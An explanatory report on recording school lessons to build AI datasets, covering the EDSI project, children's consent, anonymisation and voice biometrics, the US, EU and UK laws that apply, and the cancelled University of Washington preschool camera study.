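# Recording children's classrooms for AI research: consent, anonymisation and limits on data sharing

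## Who records classrooms for AI research, and what the recordings contain

Researchers record school lessons to train and test artificial intelligence (AI) for education, such as software that transcribes children's speech or gives teachers feedback on class discussions. A typical dataset combines sound, video and a written transcript of each lesson, often with test scores and survey answers from the same pupils. Most people in these recordings are children, who cannot legally consent to research, so their parents decide for them. The researchers then have to decide what to remove from the recordings and who can have access to the rest.

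Much of what makes a recording useful also makes a child recognisable. Researchers need the voices of real ten-year-olds to build a speech recogniser for that age group, and they need to know who is speaking to study which pupils get to speak in class.

### The EDSI project and its forerunners

The Center for Educational Data Science and Innovation (EDSI) at the University of Maryland plans to record mathematics lessons in grades 4 to 8 (roughly ages nine to fourteen) between 2025 and 2027, with a target of 300 teachers (Liu, Krall and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework for Building High-Quality Education Data for R&D*). Researchers at Harvard and Stanford are partners. The Gates Foundation, the Walton Family Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative fund the project.

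Liu and colleagues argue that general AI models learn from internet data, which contain little about how a particular pupil comes to misunderstand fractions. They want to give "convenient access to researchers and solution providers", where "solution providers" means companies that make educational software. The University of Maryland's launch announcement, *UMD Researchers Build AI Database to Improve Math Learning Outcomes*, says that companies could, for example, train language models on the data to design curricula.

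Collection is due to run until 2027, and EDSI's accounts of its progress differ. *Who Speaks and How Does That Matter* (2026), EDSI's notice for a talk in January, refers to 300 teachers' lessons as if the centre already had them. EDSI's undated project page, *Benchmark Data Collection*, describes the centre as "creating" the dataset. EDSI is also developing tools from the recordings, and its undated *Speech Technology* page lists work on recognising individual pupils and on scoring the emotion in their speech.

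Two American studies from around 2010 came before it. The Measures of Effective Teaching project (MET), which the Gates Foundation also funded, filmed lessons in six large school districts. The *Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) Longitudinal Database Guide* from ICPSR, the University of Michigan archive that keeps the recordings, lists 2,741 teachers in 317 schools in the first year and about 12,000 class sessions. The National Center for Teacher Effectiveness (NCTE) at Harvard recorded fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons in four districts between 2010 and 2013. In *The NCTE Transcripts*, Demszky and Hill (2022) published 1,660 lesson transcripts from 317 teachers, with linked data on 10,817 pupils.

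Both studies set out to measure teaching, and AI came later. Liu and colleagues complain that older datasets often lack sound clear enough to make out what pupils say, and rarely include transcripts. In their own design, they prioritise pupils' speech and aim to identify each speaker, so that researchers can follow one child's contributions over time and connect them to surveys and school records.

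### One lesson, from microphone to database

At the start of the school year, each participating pupil reads a standard text aloud for 30 to 60 seconds. *Multimodal Speaker Identification in Classroom Environments* (Chrzan, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) uses these samples from EDSI's collection to recognise the same voices in lessons. Software converts each sample into speaker embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for recordings of the same voice. A voice sample with a name attached is among the most direct identifiers the project holds.

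*AI Goes to School for Math-Instruction Study* (Tucker, 2025) describes recording in a North Carolina middle school with five microphones and a camera that turns on its tripod. The video captures faces, clothes, where people sit and any names on the wall, while the audio captures voices. All of this can be personally identifiable information (PII), which means anything that identifies a person, alone or combined with other information. One software provider told Liu and colleagues that people in the field now treat voices as PII, but did not in 2017 because they had no technology to trace a voice back to its speaker.

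Microphone placement also affects what the recordings contain. Liu and colleagues interviewed 22 experts, who strongly recommended capturing good sound from small-group tables because pupils reason aloud with each other there. Pupils are presumably also most likely to talk about home, or about one another, at these tables.

EDSI's researchers merge the five audio tracks into one file, which goes to TranscribeMe, a commercial transcription service. An outside company handles the children's voices before the researchers have worked out who is speaking. TranscribeMe returns the text of the lesson with a start and end time for each utterance and labels such as "S1" and "S2" to show which turns share a speaker (known as diarization).

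Transcripts often include names in what people say, even though the labels contain none. If a teacher asks "What do you think, Jason?", the next speaker is probably Jason. Chrzan and colleagues give the transcript to a language model to make this kind of inference. Anyone else with the transcript and a class list could do the same, even if the voices in the recording were disguised.

Each child usually says little. Chrzan and colleagues studied eight lessons, which averaged about an hour and 500 utterances each. A pupil's turn lasted 1.7 seconds on average, and a teacher's lasted ten. In the NCTE transcripts, teachers spoke 88% of the words, and all the pupils together spoke roughly 700 words per lesson. Transcribers marked something as inaudible in 21% of pupils' utterances, against 4% of teachers'. One of the experts in Liu and colleagues' interviews argued that quiet pupils are harder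 to identify because they reveal so little. But EDSI follows its classes over time, so it accumulates more speech from each child.

The researchers also attach school records: the class roster, the seating chart, demographic details, test scores, and survey answers from pupils and teachers. A seating chart makes it possible to name a pupil from where they sit in the video. Two annotators who had the sound, video, seating chart and roster could name the speaker of about two thirds of the utterances in Chrzan and colleagues' eight lessons.

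Other records identify children less directly. Age, school and home language are quasi-identifiers, details that identify no one alone but may do so in combination. Of the NCTE pupils overall, 8% were Asian and 13% received special education. A class of 25 with the same make-up would have two Asian pupils and about three in special education, and seldom more than one child who was both. If a row in the data described such a child, many parents at the school would know who it was. Identifying a person from de-identified data is called re-identification.

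De-identification means removing or replacing identifying details, which leaves some risk of identification. In the NCTE transcripts, for instance, "Student J" replaces a pupil's name. Anonymisation is the stricter legal standard, met only when people are no longer reasonably identifiable. Engineers also use the word for disguising a voice, whether or not the result meets that standard. Researchers do not always distinguish de-identification from anonymisation. Demszky and Hill call their transcripts "fully anonymized" but refer to "de-identified data" in their note on consent.

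Liu and colleagues suggest that detaching faces from pupils' ID numbers may be enough to de-identify video, but that anonymising it would mean blurring every face. Even blurring may fall short of the legal standard if the children's voices remain audible. Liu and colleagues plan a process that "fully anonymizes" personally identifiable information, but later acknowledge that automatic and full anonymisation is unlikely. Some of their interviewees were more doubtful, and one advised against releasing even raw transcripts.

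### What researchers build from the data

Most classroom tools start from a transcript, so speech recognition for children is an obvious thing to build. DrivenData, which runs data science competitions, used money from the Gates Foundation to collect transcribed child speech and hold a contest that ended in April 2026. According to DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti*, the best entries had less than half the error rate of the best existing children's model. DrivenData then released an open model based on those entries. Its word error rate (wrong, missing and added words divided by words spoken) is 10% for ages eight to eleven and 31% for ages three and four. The test recordings came from several collections of child speech, and a lesson in which thirty pupils talk at once could well be harder to transcribe.

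Feedback tools search a transcript for things that good teachers tend to do. Experts labelled some exchanges for features such as uptake, where a teacher builds on a pupil's idea. Demszky and Hill trained a language model on these exchanges to find the same features in the remaining transcripts. Classroom observers tended to give better ratings to lessons with more uptake, and the pupils of teachers who gave such lessons tended to have larger test gains. This correlation does not establish that feedback on uptake would improve teaching. EDSI, which has its own feedback tool, M-Powering Teachers, cites research in which private, automated feedback improved instruction and some pupil outcomes "in some cases".

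Video could add what a transcript leaves out. Bueno, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained models on 164 hours of classroom video and 68 lesson transcripts to recognise teaching activities, as a basis for such feedback. Several of them also entered a competition on the same problem. Kucharczyk reports the results in *Meet the winners of the AI for Advancing Instruction Challenge*. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the winning entry scored 0.93 at spotting a seated teacher, 0.77 at spotting a raised hand, and 0.05 at detecting pupils who were talking to each other about the task. It judged activities from the picture alone, so clear sound from group tables might help a great deal. That is a reason to record more of what children say to each other, though such talk is also more revealing.

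Researchers also build benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI models. In June 2026 Digital Promise (2026), an American education organisation, announced the first grants from a $26 million programme for open datasets, models and benchmarks. One grant funds public rankings of speech recognition systems in educational settings. Bull's *Launching the K-12 AI Infrastructure Platform* introduces the website that distributes such material. The site opened with nine datasets, including TalkMoves, a collection of classroom transcripts. Its first benchmark tests how well models grade pupils' science answers, and the latest models got just over half the grades right. A benchmark is most useful when any developer can run it, which gives researchers a strong reason to release the data openly.

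Some planned tools would produce new information about the children. EDSI is developing an emotion model that scores how positive, excited and assertive the speaker sounds in each utterance. In interviews with Liu and colleagues, experts suggested using classroom speech to diagnose speech delays and learning disabilities. A recording of a fractions lesson could therefore contain medical information that neither the child nor the parents knew about when they agreed to the recording.

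### The people with a stake in a recording

The child bears most of the risk but has the least legal say. Parental consent, which US research rules call "permission", is a parent's or guardian's agreement to the child's participation. Researchers also seek assent, which is the child's own affirmative agreement. They can have parental consent without the child's assent, for example if a father signs the form in September and his daughter tells the researcher in November that she would rather not be filmed.

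A classroom microphone picks up everyone within range, including children whose parents refused consent. Recordings can also contain information about children and their families in what others say, such as when one pupil mentions that Jason's father has lost his job.

Teachers consent for themselves, and they are the easiest people in the room to identify, since there is usually only one and that teacher does most of the talking. Someone who recognises the teacher and knows the year can narrow every child in the recording down to a few class lists. Teachers also have their jobs to think about. According to the Gates Foundation's *Measures of Effective Teaching* (2018), one premise of MET was that a teacher's evaluation should depend significantly on pupils' achievement gains. The experts whom Liu and colleagues interviewed rejected using EDSI's data to evaluate teachers, but the list of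 possible uses from the same interviews includes predicting teacher effectiveness "for summative purposes", meaning for a final judgement.

Schools and their districts hold the rosters and test scores, and the EDSI team needs a data privacy agreement with each partner district. An ethics board, in the US an institutional review board (IRB), must approve the research before it starts. Funders influence how widely the results are shared. The Gates Foundation has funded work on MET, EDSI and the children's speech contest, and it supports the Digital Promise programme, where everything grantees produce will carry an open licence.

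Later users of the recordings are the hardest party to describe to a parent, because some of them do not exist yet. Parents in the NCTE study agreed that researchers could share de-identified data for research. Demszky and Hill later trained a language model, RoBERTa, on the children's lessons. RoBERTa came out in 2019, six years after the last recording.

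## Which laws apply and who can authorise a recording

The laws that apply to a classroom recording depend on who makes it, what it is for, where the school is and who will hold the data. In California, a teacher who records a lesson to improve their own teaching does not need the principal's approval. A university that records the same lesson for a database open to software companies may need agreement from the teacher, the principal, the school district, each child and one of their parents.

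Suppose a public university records mathematics lessons in a state school (an American "public school"). It uses voice samples to work out which pupil is speaking, adds test scores from the school's files, and wants to share the results with companies. EDSI's project is similar.

### The American research rules

The US federal rules on research with people cover studies that the government conducts or pays for. Middle Tennessee State University's *Federal Code for Working with Minors* reproduces the part on children, which applies to research that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducts or supports. The Department of Education has its own version. Private foundations fund EDSI, so the federal rules may not bind it directly, but American universities commonly hold all their research to the same standard.

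Under these rules, a child is anyone below the legal age for agreeing to the study's procedures, which depends on local law. For a study with no more than minimal risk, the ethics board must find that the researchers will properly seek the children's assent and their parents' consent. The eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, still had this wording on 1 October 2026 in *Research not involving greater than minimal risk*. One parent's agreement can be enough. The board judges whether the children are mature enough to assent, either for the whole group or child by child. Failure to object does not by itself count as assent.

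Minimal risk means roughly the risks of ordinary life, and a board would probably put a recorded lesson in that category. The rules allow riskier research if it is likely to benefit the children who take part or if it studies a disorder or condition they have, but a recording of a fractions lesson does neither. The only option left would be for the head of HHS to consult a panel of experts and invite public comment. If a board decided that giving children's voices to companies carried more than minimal risk, the plan for sharing could therefore prevent the recording itself. The same board might approve the project if the recordings stayed on a server from which outsiders could not copy them.

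An ethics board can waive parental consent where asking parents would not protect the child, as in a study of neglected children, but it must substitute another protection. It can also waive consent for minimal-risk research that researchers could not practicably carry out without the waiver. Opt-out consent, in which researchers include every child whose parents do not refuse, usually relies on this second waiver, because a parent who never opened the letter has not agreed. A team that can send forms home with every pupil may find it hard to argue that asking for consent is impracticable.

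Some classroom research is exempt from these requirements. The exemption, as reproduced by MRDC, the US Army's medical research command, covers research in ordinary educational settings that "specifically involves normal educational practices". The practices must be unlikely to harm pupils' opportunity to learn required content or the assessment of their teachers. Researchers can use this exemption for studies of children, but the exemption for surveys and observation is much narrower when children take part. According to Ohio University, it then covers only educational tests and the observation of public behaviour by researchers who do not join in.

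Recording lessons to train AI probably does not count as a normal educational practice. Fresno State's *Educational Settings Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) gives established teaching methods, curriculum content and accepted ways of managing a class as examples. A fractions lesson fits, and so would a comparison of two ways of teaching it. Asking each pupil to read a passage aloud so that software can recognise their voice fits less well. The condition about assessing teachers could also be hard to meet, because the possible uses that Liu and colleagues collected for EDSI's data include predicting teacher effectiveness. Even an exempt study must comply with school privacy law and state law.

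### School records under FERPA

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) applies to schools and districts that receive federal education money. The U.S. Department of Education's FERPA regulations require a school to get a parent's signed and dated consent before it discloses personally identifiable information from a pupil's education records, unless an exception applies. Pupils sign for themselves from the age of 18.

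A recording is an education record if it relates directly to a pupil and is kept by the school or someone acting for it. *When is a photo or video of a student an education record*, guidance from the U.S. Department of Education, gives examples. A classroom video of a pupil having a seizure is that pupil's record, because the emergency becomes the focus. A video is not a pupil's record merely because they appear in the background. It can also count as a pupil's record if the person filming meant to focus on that pupil, or if it contains identifying information from the pupil's records.

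The university could argue that a wide shot of a whole class, stored on its own computers for its own research, is not any student's education record. That argument would be weaker if the school kept a copy, especially of close-up footage from one table. It would not cover the class roster and test scores, because these come from the school's files. FERPA therefore applies when the roster and scores are linked to the lessons, even if it does not cover the raw video.

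Parental consent gives the university the most freedom. The consent form must specify the records, state the purpose and identify the "party or class of parties" who will receive them. "Companies that develop educational software" would presumably count as a class, so parents could authorise sharing with firms that do not exist yet. A form that mentions only researchers would not authorise sharing with companies.

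A district can also share identifiable records without parental consent under the studies exception. The study must be for the district or on its behalf, and improving instruction is one of the permitted purposes. The district does not have to initiate the study or endorse its results, but it must sign an agreement with the university that sets out the purpose, scope and duration. The university must ensure that only staff with a legitimate interest can identify the pupils, and it must destroy the identifying information once the study no longer needs it. The university could use this exception to link test scores to lessons, but not to give companies identifiable recordings. The duty to destroy identifying information also makes the exception difficult to use for a database that researchers want to keep using.

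A school can treat an outside contractor as one of its own officials if the contractor does work that school employees would otherwise do and the school directly controls how the contractor uses the records. A transcription company that works for the university would probably not qualify, so the university should name it in the consent form or cover it in the agreement with the district.

A school may release de-identified records to anyone, including companies, without consent once it has removed all PII and reasonably determined that no pupil is identifiable, taking into account other releases and other available information. A university that received the records from a school may do the same. Either can attach a code to each pupil's data so that education researchers can match records from the same source, provided that nobody can use the code to identify the child.

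The pupils' voices are the obstacle to this kind of release. PII under FERPA includes any "biometric record", meaning a record of a biological or behavioural characteristic, such as a voiceprint or facial characteristics, that software can use to recognise a person. The speaker embeddings that EDSI makes from pupils' reading samples fit this description closely. A plain sound recording is not a voiceprint, but anyone with suitable software can make a voiceprint from it.

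### Companies that collect children's speech online

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) protects children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and tightened the regulations in its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025). Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply, according to Mondaq's *FTC Finalizes Amendments to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act Rule*.

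The current *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (eCFR) now counts voiceprints and facial templates as personal information, along with sound and video files of a child. A company must get verifiable consent from a parent before it collects any of these, and separate consent before it discloses them to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC's commentary on the amendments gives training AI as an example of a purpose that is not integral. A parent can therefore let a reading app record a child but refuse to let the app's maker pass the recordings to an AI developer. The FTC had also proposed letting schools consent in parents' place for educational uses, but left this out of the final amendments.

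Most of this would not apply to the university, because COPPA binds commercial operators of websites and online services, and most nonprofit organisations are exempt. A university that puts microphones in a classroom is not an operator, and a company that later receives the files did not collect them online from a child. So a company that gathers classroom speech through its own app needs separate parental consent to share it, while a company that gets similar recordings from a university probably has no duties under COPPA. The law also stops applying when a pupil turns 13, partway through the grades that EDSI records.

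### Recording and biometric laws in three states

State laws differ on who must agree to a recording. Under the Texas Education Code's *Parental Rights and Responsibilities*, which legislators tightened from 1 September 2025, an employee or contractor of a school district needs a parent's written consent before making a video of a child or recording the child's voice. The parent has to sign the form and return it to the district, so opt-out consent is not enough. The rule also applies to an employee who authorises someone else's recording, such as a principal who lets the university's researchers in, even though the researchers are not district employees.

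In Texas, district staff do not need consent for a recording used only for "a purpose related to regular classroom instruction". A teacher who wants to review a lesson could rely on this exception, but it would be hard to argue that it covers a dataset for training speech recognisers. District staff do need consent before they collect or disclose a child's voiceprint, unless another law authorises it. The same rule applies to psychological tests, which the code defines broadly enough to include a survey of attitudes or feelings. A questionnaire that asks pupils whether they enjoy mathematics could qualify.

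California's *Education Code section 51512* bans recording in a classroom without the prior consent of the teacher and the principal, which must be given to promote an educational purpose. Wilfully breaking this rule is a misdemeanour for anyone except a pupil. *Education Code section 44034* lets teachers record themselves, but it covers only sound, not video. Neither section mentions parents, so in California the requirement to ask them comes mainly from the research rules and FERPA.

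California's general eavesdropping law also requires the consent of everyone involved before anyone records a confidential communication, according to RCFP, an organisation that gives American journalists legal help. A discussion in front of thirty people is hardly confidential, but two pupils whispering at a table might have a better claim to confidentiality, especially if they can't see the microphone.

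The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers voiceprints and scans of face geometry, which can be extracted from a recording, but not photographs. Before a private organisation collects a child's voiceprint, it must tell the child's legal representative in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It may not sell the voiceprint or otherwise profit from it. Families can sue for $1,000 if the organisation was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose, or for their actual losses if those are greater. For a class of 25, that is at least $25,000 or $125,000, plus legal fees. Since 2024, a family can recover only once when an organisation collects the same child's voiceprint repeatedly in the same way.

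Government agencies and their contractors are exempt, which probably protects a state university. The act also exempts financial institutions subject to federal financial privacy law. Federal courts have applied this exemption to private universities because they lend money to students, as in *Duerr v. Bradley University* (2022). A software company that received recordings of Illinois pupils would face much more legal risk. If it made voiceprints from the recordings, it would probably need its own written release from every family.

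### Legal bases in the EU and the UK

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any handling of personal data, and consent is only one of six. The UK kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU.

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. According to the GDPR's preamble, consent is unlikely to be free when there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly if the organisation asking is a public authority. *Consent in Schools*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in December 2026, argues that state schools are often in this position. Schooling is compulsory, and few families can change schools if they dislike the technology at their current one.

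The argument is most convincing for technology that a school introduces for everyone, such as facial recognition. A research project is different if a child can decline and still get the same lesson. Even so, parents may worry about how a refusal will look when the request comes through the class teacher. The university could reduce this worry by asking families directly and not telling the school who refused, but refusals are difficult to keep private if those children have to sit out of the camera's view.

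A public university can use another legal basis, because research is part of its public task. The University of Eastern Finland's *Privacy Notice for Scientific Research* (2026) covers a project to build a speech recogniser that transcribes Finnish children's speech exactly as they pronounce it, including mistakes, to help speech therapists assess disorders. The researchers selected a task in the public interest, specifically scientific research, as their legal basis and did not select consent.

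This project is much easier to justify than a classroom database. The recordings come from *Lahjoita puhetta* ("Donate speech"), an existing Finnish collection, and include no names or contact details. Under the notice, only four named people may process them, on computers in Finland, and nobody outside the group receives the data. The researchers expect to finish in November 2027 and will then delete their copies. A university that wanted to give companies recordings of a whole class would have to show that its public task required this too.

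Private organisations often rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that applies when the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh the organisation's reasons for using their data. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), an English charity, films lessons to show teachers good practice. Under its *Privacy notice for those taking part in a recording*, EEF relies mainly on legitimate interests for sound recordings of adults and pupils aged 16 or over, and asks for consent to record younger children's voices and for most filming. A public authority cannot use legitimate interests for its official tasks, so a charity and a state university might need different legal bases to record the same lesson.

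### When a voice becomes biometric data

The GDPR has additional rules for sensitive data, including biometric data used to uniquely identify a person. A recording of a child's voice is already personal data, but it becomes biometric data only when processed with technology that can uniquely identify the child.

The Finnish researchers identify no speakers, and they ticked none of the special grounds for using sensitive data. The university in the example compares the voices in each lesson with named samples, which very probably counts as biometric identification. If assistants instead named the speakers from the video and the seating chart, the transcript would contain the same names, but the university would create no biometric data. It is less clear how the rules apply to software that separates the voices in a lesson without naming anyone. Under FERPA, however, a voiceprint is a biometric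 record whether or not anyone uses it to identify a child.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national privacy regulators. Under its draft guidelines on research (EDPB, 2026), researchers may use sensitive data if EU or national law permits it for their purpose and sets suitable safeguards. Otherwise they can ask for explicit consent. In a country with no such law, the university could rely on its public task for the recording but would still need parents' explicit consent for the voice matching. This would again raise doubts about whether parents can freely refuse a school.

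The draft also covers research whose purposes are not fully known when the data are collected. Parents can give broad consent to an area of research, or dynamic consent, which researchers renew or extend as new uses come up. Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines* reports that both kinds require extra safeguards, such as independent oversight. Both kinds would suit a classroom database, though "research on mathematics teaching" is a much clearer area for a parent to agree to than "research and product development".

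Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, researchers who reuse existing data would not have to show that their purpose is compatible with the original one. They would still need a suitable legal basis, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*. Companies could also benefit if their work is genuinely scientific. The EDPB would judge this by six factors, including method, ethics, verifiability and independence. A company that tested speech recognisers on children's voices and published the results might qualify, but one that used the voices to improve a product and published nothing probably would not. The consultation on the draft closed on 25 June 2026.

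### Coded data, trained models and emotion recognition

Companies may not need to know who the children are, so the university could replace names with codes and keep the key to itself, which is known as pseudonymisation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on such data in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. An EU agency had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a failed bank and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone, but that they remain personal data for whoever holds the key. It also held that an organisation collecting personal data must tell people at that time who will receive the data, even if the recipient could not identify anyone.

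The university therefore has to tell families about the companies before it starts recording. The ruling also makes it easier to share transcripts than audio, because a company that receives the children's real voices has more ways to identify them.

EU legislators are still debating changes to these rules. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus package in November 2025, and the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The package would also give the GDPR its first definition of scientific research (Wyber, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, 2026). That definition could affect which companies benefit from the research rules. Negotiations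 had not begun when Science Europe, an association of research organisations, published its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* on 27 November.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats research as scientific if it can reasonably be described that way, whether or not it is commercial.

Instead of recordings, the university could share a model that it has trained on them. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB said that such a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, as is the chance of obtaining them through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. A small model that outputs only text might well meet this test. A model that generates children's speech would need closer examination, since it could reproduce a real child's voice. The EDPB has yet to publish its detailed guidance on anonymisation, but when it announced the research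 guidelines, it said that it had set up a team to finish that guidance faster (EDPB, 2026).

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only systems that use biometric data such as the voice or face, so a tool that judged emotion from the transcript alone would be outside it. The act's preamble lists excitement among the emotions, so EDSI's planned model, which scores how excited a speaker sounds, would probably be illegal in an EU classroom, whether it scored the pupils or the teacher. The act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so a European university could study such a model, but a company could not sell it to schools. The UK has no equivalent ban.

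### Why a signed consent form may not be enough

Ethics boards usually expect parental consent whatever the legal basis is. In Europe, a parent may therefore sign a consent form even though the university's legal authority to use the data comes from its public task, not from the form. The form still records what the family agreed to and what the researchers promised. If a parent refuses, the university's public task might allow it to record the child anyway, but an ethics board would be unlikely to approve this.

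The difference matters when a parent changes their mind. If consent is the legal basis, a father can withdraw it, and the university then has no basis for continuing to use his daughter's data. If the basis is a public task, he can object, but he may have no right to have the data erased, as stated in the Finnish notice to participants. If the university has promised its ethics board that it will remove any child's data on request, it should still do so. A form that promises withdrawal should state which data the researchers will delete.

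American researchers can run into a similar problem. An ethics board may approve a consent form that still does not allow the district to release test scores, because the form does not specify the records or who will receive them. In Texas, the form also has to go back to the district, so a signed copy in the university's files would not be enough. The university can use one form for all of this, but it has to check the form against each law separately.

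US and EU law differ most in how they treat companies that receive the recordings. In the US, FERPA allows a company to receive properly de-identified records without the families' permission. If the data are identifiable, families can authorise the transfer by signing a sufficiently specific consent form. In the EU, a company that receives personal data needs its own legal basis, because the university's public task does not cover it. The company could rely on legitimate interests, but the GDPR requires it to give particular weight to children's interests. It could also rely on parents' consent, if the university named the company when asking for it.

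## Asking parents and children for consent

A consent form can meet every legal requirement and still leave parents unsure what they have agreed to. Many parents never reply, so researchers have to decide in advance whether to treat no reply as consent or refusal.

### From the school's agreement to the child's answer

Researchers begin with the school and its district, which control access to the classroom and to pupils' test scores. A principal can refuse the project for the whole school but can rarely agree to it on behalf of families. Van Woudenberg, Rozendaal and Buijzen (2023), in *Parents' perceptions of parental consent procedures for social science research*, suggest that a school representative could consent in parents' place when a study is part of the curriculum. A recording that software companies may use later would be hard to describe as part of the curriculum.

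The researchers then ask the teacher, since there is no point in writing to families if the teacher doesn't want to take part. The teacher may find it awkward to refuse when the principal has already welcomed the project. Asking in private helps, as does saying whether the principal will see the recordings.

Consent letters compete for parents' attention with everything else that schools send home. Van Woudenberg and colleagues cite research that found the average consent letter grew from one page in 1970 to five in 2010. They recommend explaining the study in person at a parent-teacher meeting, then sending a one-page letter and a short video through the school's usual channels. In their survey of 156 Dutch parents, who could choose several ways of replying, 64% chose email and 54% chose a website.

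A video can have subtitles in several languages, which helps parents who would struggle with a letter in English. Translation also affects data quality. Experts told Liu and colleagues that speech recognition often fails on children with less common accents, and researchers who write to families only in English will probably miss some of these children, whose recordings they need most.

Reminders don't always raise consent rates. *Strategies for maximizing consent rates for child dental health surveys* reports a randomised trial in which no extra measure worked better than the usual single letter that the child carries home. Repeated letters and promotion within the school did work better than paying the administrator who organised the forms.

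Meeting parents may raise consent rates. In *Exploring the potential of a school brushing program using a connected brush*, a trial in six schools, parents consented for 409 of 753 eligible pupils (54%). Consent averaged 64% in schools with extra support, such as a morning session for parents, though those schools may simply have been keener. *Observational research with adolescents* argues that high response rates need the help of principals, teachers, parents and pupils, and that the effort should be proportionate to the study's risks and benefits.

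The researchers ask the children last, once they know whose parents have agreed. They need a record for each child that shows the date, the version and language of the form, the parent's answer to each question and the child's own answer. Someone preparing a file for release three years later must be able to see, for example, that a girl's mother allowed sound but refused video. Chrzan and colleagues list separate percentages for audio and video consent in each of their eight classes, so EDSI evidently tracks both.

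### The University of Washington preschool study

A University of Washington plan to film preschool classes became public in May 2026, after parents' objections had ended it. 404 Media's *Researchers Wanted Preschool Teachers to Wear Cameras to Train AI* describes the plan from a document the researchers gave parents. The lead teacher might wear a small camera that filmed roughly what the teacher saw, and the researchers might also put a fixed camera in the room. They would record for up to 150 minutes in a morning, on up to four visits in one month, for a maximum of ten hours per class.

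Gail Joseph and the university's Cultivate Learning team led the study, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Parents Revolt After College Tries Surveillance Experiment On Kids, Report Shows*. They wanted to build AI tools that assess how well teachers and children interact. Staff would watch and label the videos, and the team would use the labels to improve its models.

The consent form described the visits precisely but was vague about how the footage would be used. Video "may be processed using cloud-based AI services", according to the wording quoted in Landymore's *Parents Explode in Fury at School's Plan to Constantly Film Their Children*, but the form did not name the companies or models. Its list of purposes included the words "not limited to". Cox (2026) reported in 404 Media that the team might also show footage in papers and at conferences, with faces blurred and names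 edited out "whenever possible". Other researchers might receive data for future studies of early education.

One parent told 404 Media that she was troubled by the idea of her child's likeness in unknown AI tools. The form left her with many questions even though she was a native English speaker. She added that many families at the school were migrants, and that the researchers had not provided the form in any of their languages.

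Faith Boninger, co-director of the National Education Policy Center, wanted to know who would receive the data, how long the researchers would keep it and who was funding the work. She had seen only excerpts of the document and acknowledged that the rest might answer her questions. According to PetaPixel's *Plan For Teachers to Record Children For AI Training Purposes Scrapped*, she also objected to the phrase "not limited to" because it left room for uses that nobody had foreseen.

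People still disagree about whether the study was opt-in or opt-out. Cox first wrote that the researchers had presented it as opt-out. PetaPixel and Landymore repeated this, as did Privacy International in *Opt-out study involving bodyworn cameras in classrooms to train AI cancelled*. The 404 Media article now says only that one parent understood the study as opt-out, and it adds the university's account.

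David Rey, a university spokesperson, told the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, that the researchers would have left out a whole class if they had lacked parental permission for any child in it. If so, the study was stricter than ordinary opt-in consent, under which a parent who doesn't reply keeps only their own child out.

The form introduced the cameras with the words "With your permission", which fits the university's version. But parents could not tell from those words what would happen if they never returned the form, so a careful reader could have interpreted it either way. Adding the sentence "If we do not hear from you, we will not film your child" would have prevented the argument.

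Jackson Holtz, another spokesperson, told 404 Media that the university first approached parents to find out how families would feel about such a project. He said the university had ended the study because of their early responses and was no longer looking for sites. His account of the first approach is a little hard to reconcile with a form that specified the number and length of the visits, because most parents would take that as a request to join a study that was going ahead. The university also removed the description of the study from its website after 404 Media asked for comment.

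### What a form should say when the data may train AI

Boninger's questions apply to any classroom dataset. The experts whom Liu and colleagues interviewed had similar advice: a form should state how long researchers can use the data, what for, and how a family can withdraw, if it can. For a project like EDSI's, the form should cover at least the following:

- What the researchers record and when. This includes material collected outside the lesson, such as the reading sample that lets software recognise a child's voice, and any test scores or survey answers.
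- Which AI models will process the recordings, which ones the researchers will train on them, and what those models do. Parents may accept a transcription tool but object to one that scores their child's emotions or looks for signs of a speech disorder.
- Who will use the data. "Researchers" does not cover software companies. If companies get access, the form should say whether they receive transcripts or the children's real voices, and whether they may use them in products they sell.
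- Who is paying for the work.
- When the team will delete the raw recordings, and when it will delete the file that links names to codes.
- What nobody can take back. Once other people have downloaded a dataset, the university cannot make them delete it. One of Liu and colleagues' experts said that the form should state that the data "will be redistributed indefinitely".
- What happens if the parent says no, and what happens if the parent does not answer.

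A team cannot promise to destroy a file in five years if it also plans to publish that file for anyone to copy. It can instead set a deletion date for the raw video and tell parents that the published transcript will not be deleted.

The phrase "not limited to" in the University of Washington form illustrates what precise wording would change. The form said that the team would use the videos to "develop and evaluate AI models for assessing classroom interaction quality", among other purposes. A team that had settled on its plans could have written:

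> We will use the videos to train one AI model, which scores how teachers respond to children. Only university staff will use the videos. If we want to use them for anything else, we will ask you again, and we will not go ahead unless you say yes.

This wording would slow down new uses of the recordings. EDSI's funders want a dataset that can serve purposes nobody has thought of yet, but the team would have to write to thousands of families about each one. A form can instead describe a broad area, such as tools for teaching mathematics, and rule out the uses families are most likely to fear. It might promise that nobody will use the recordings to diagnose children or imitate their voices. Such a promise only works if the team also writes it into its contracts with everyone who receives the data.

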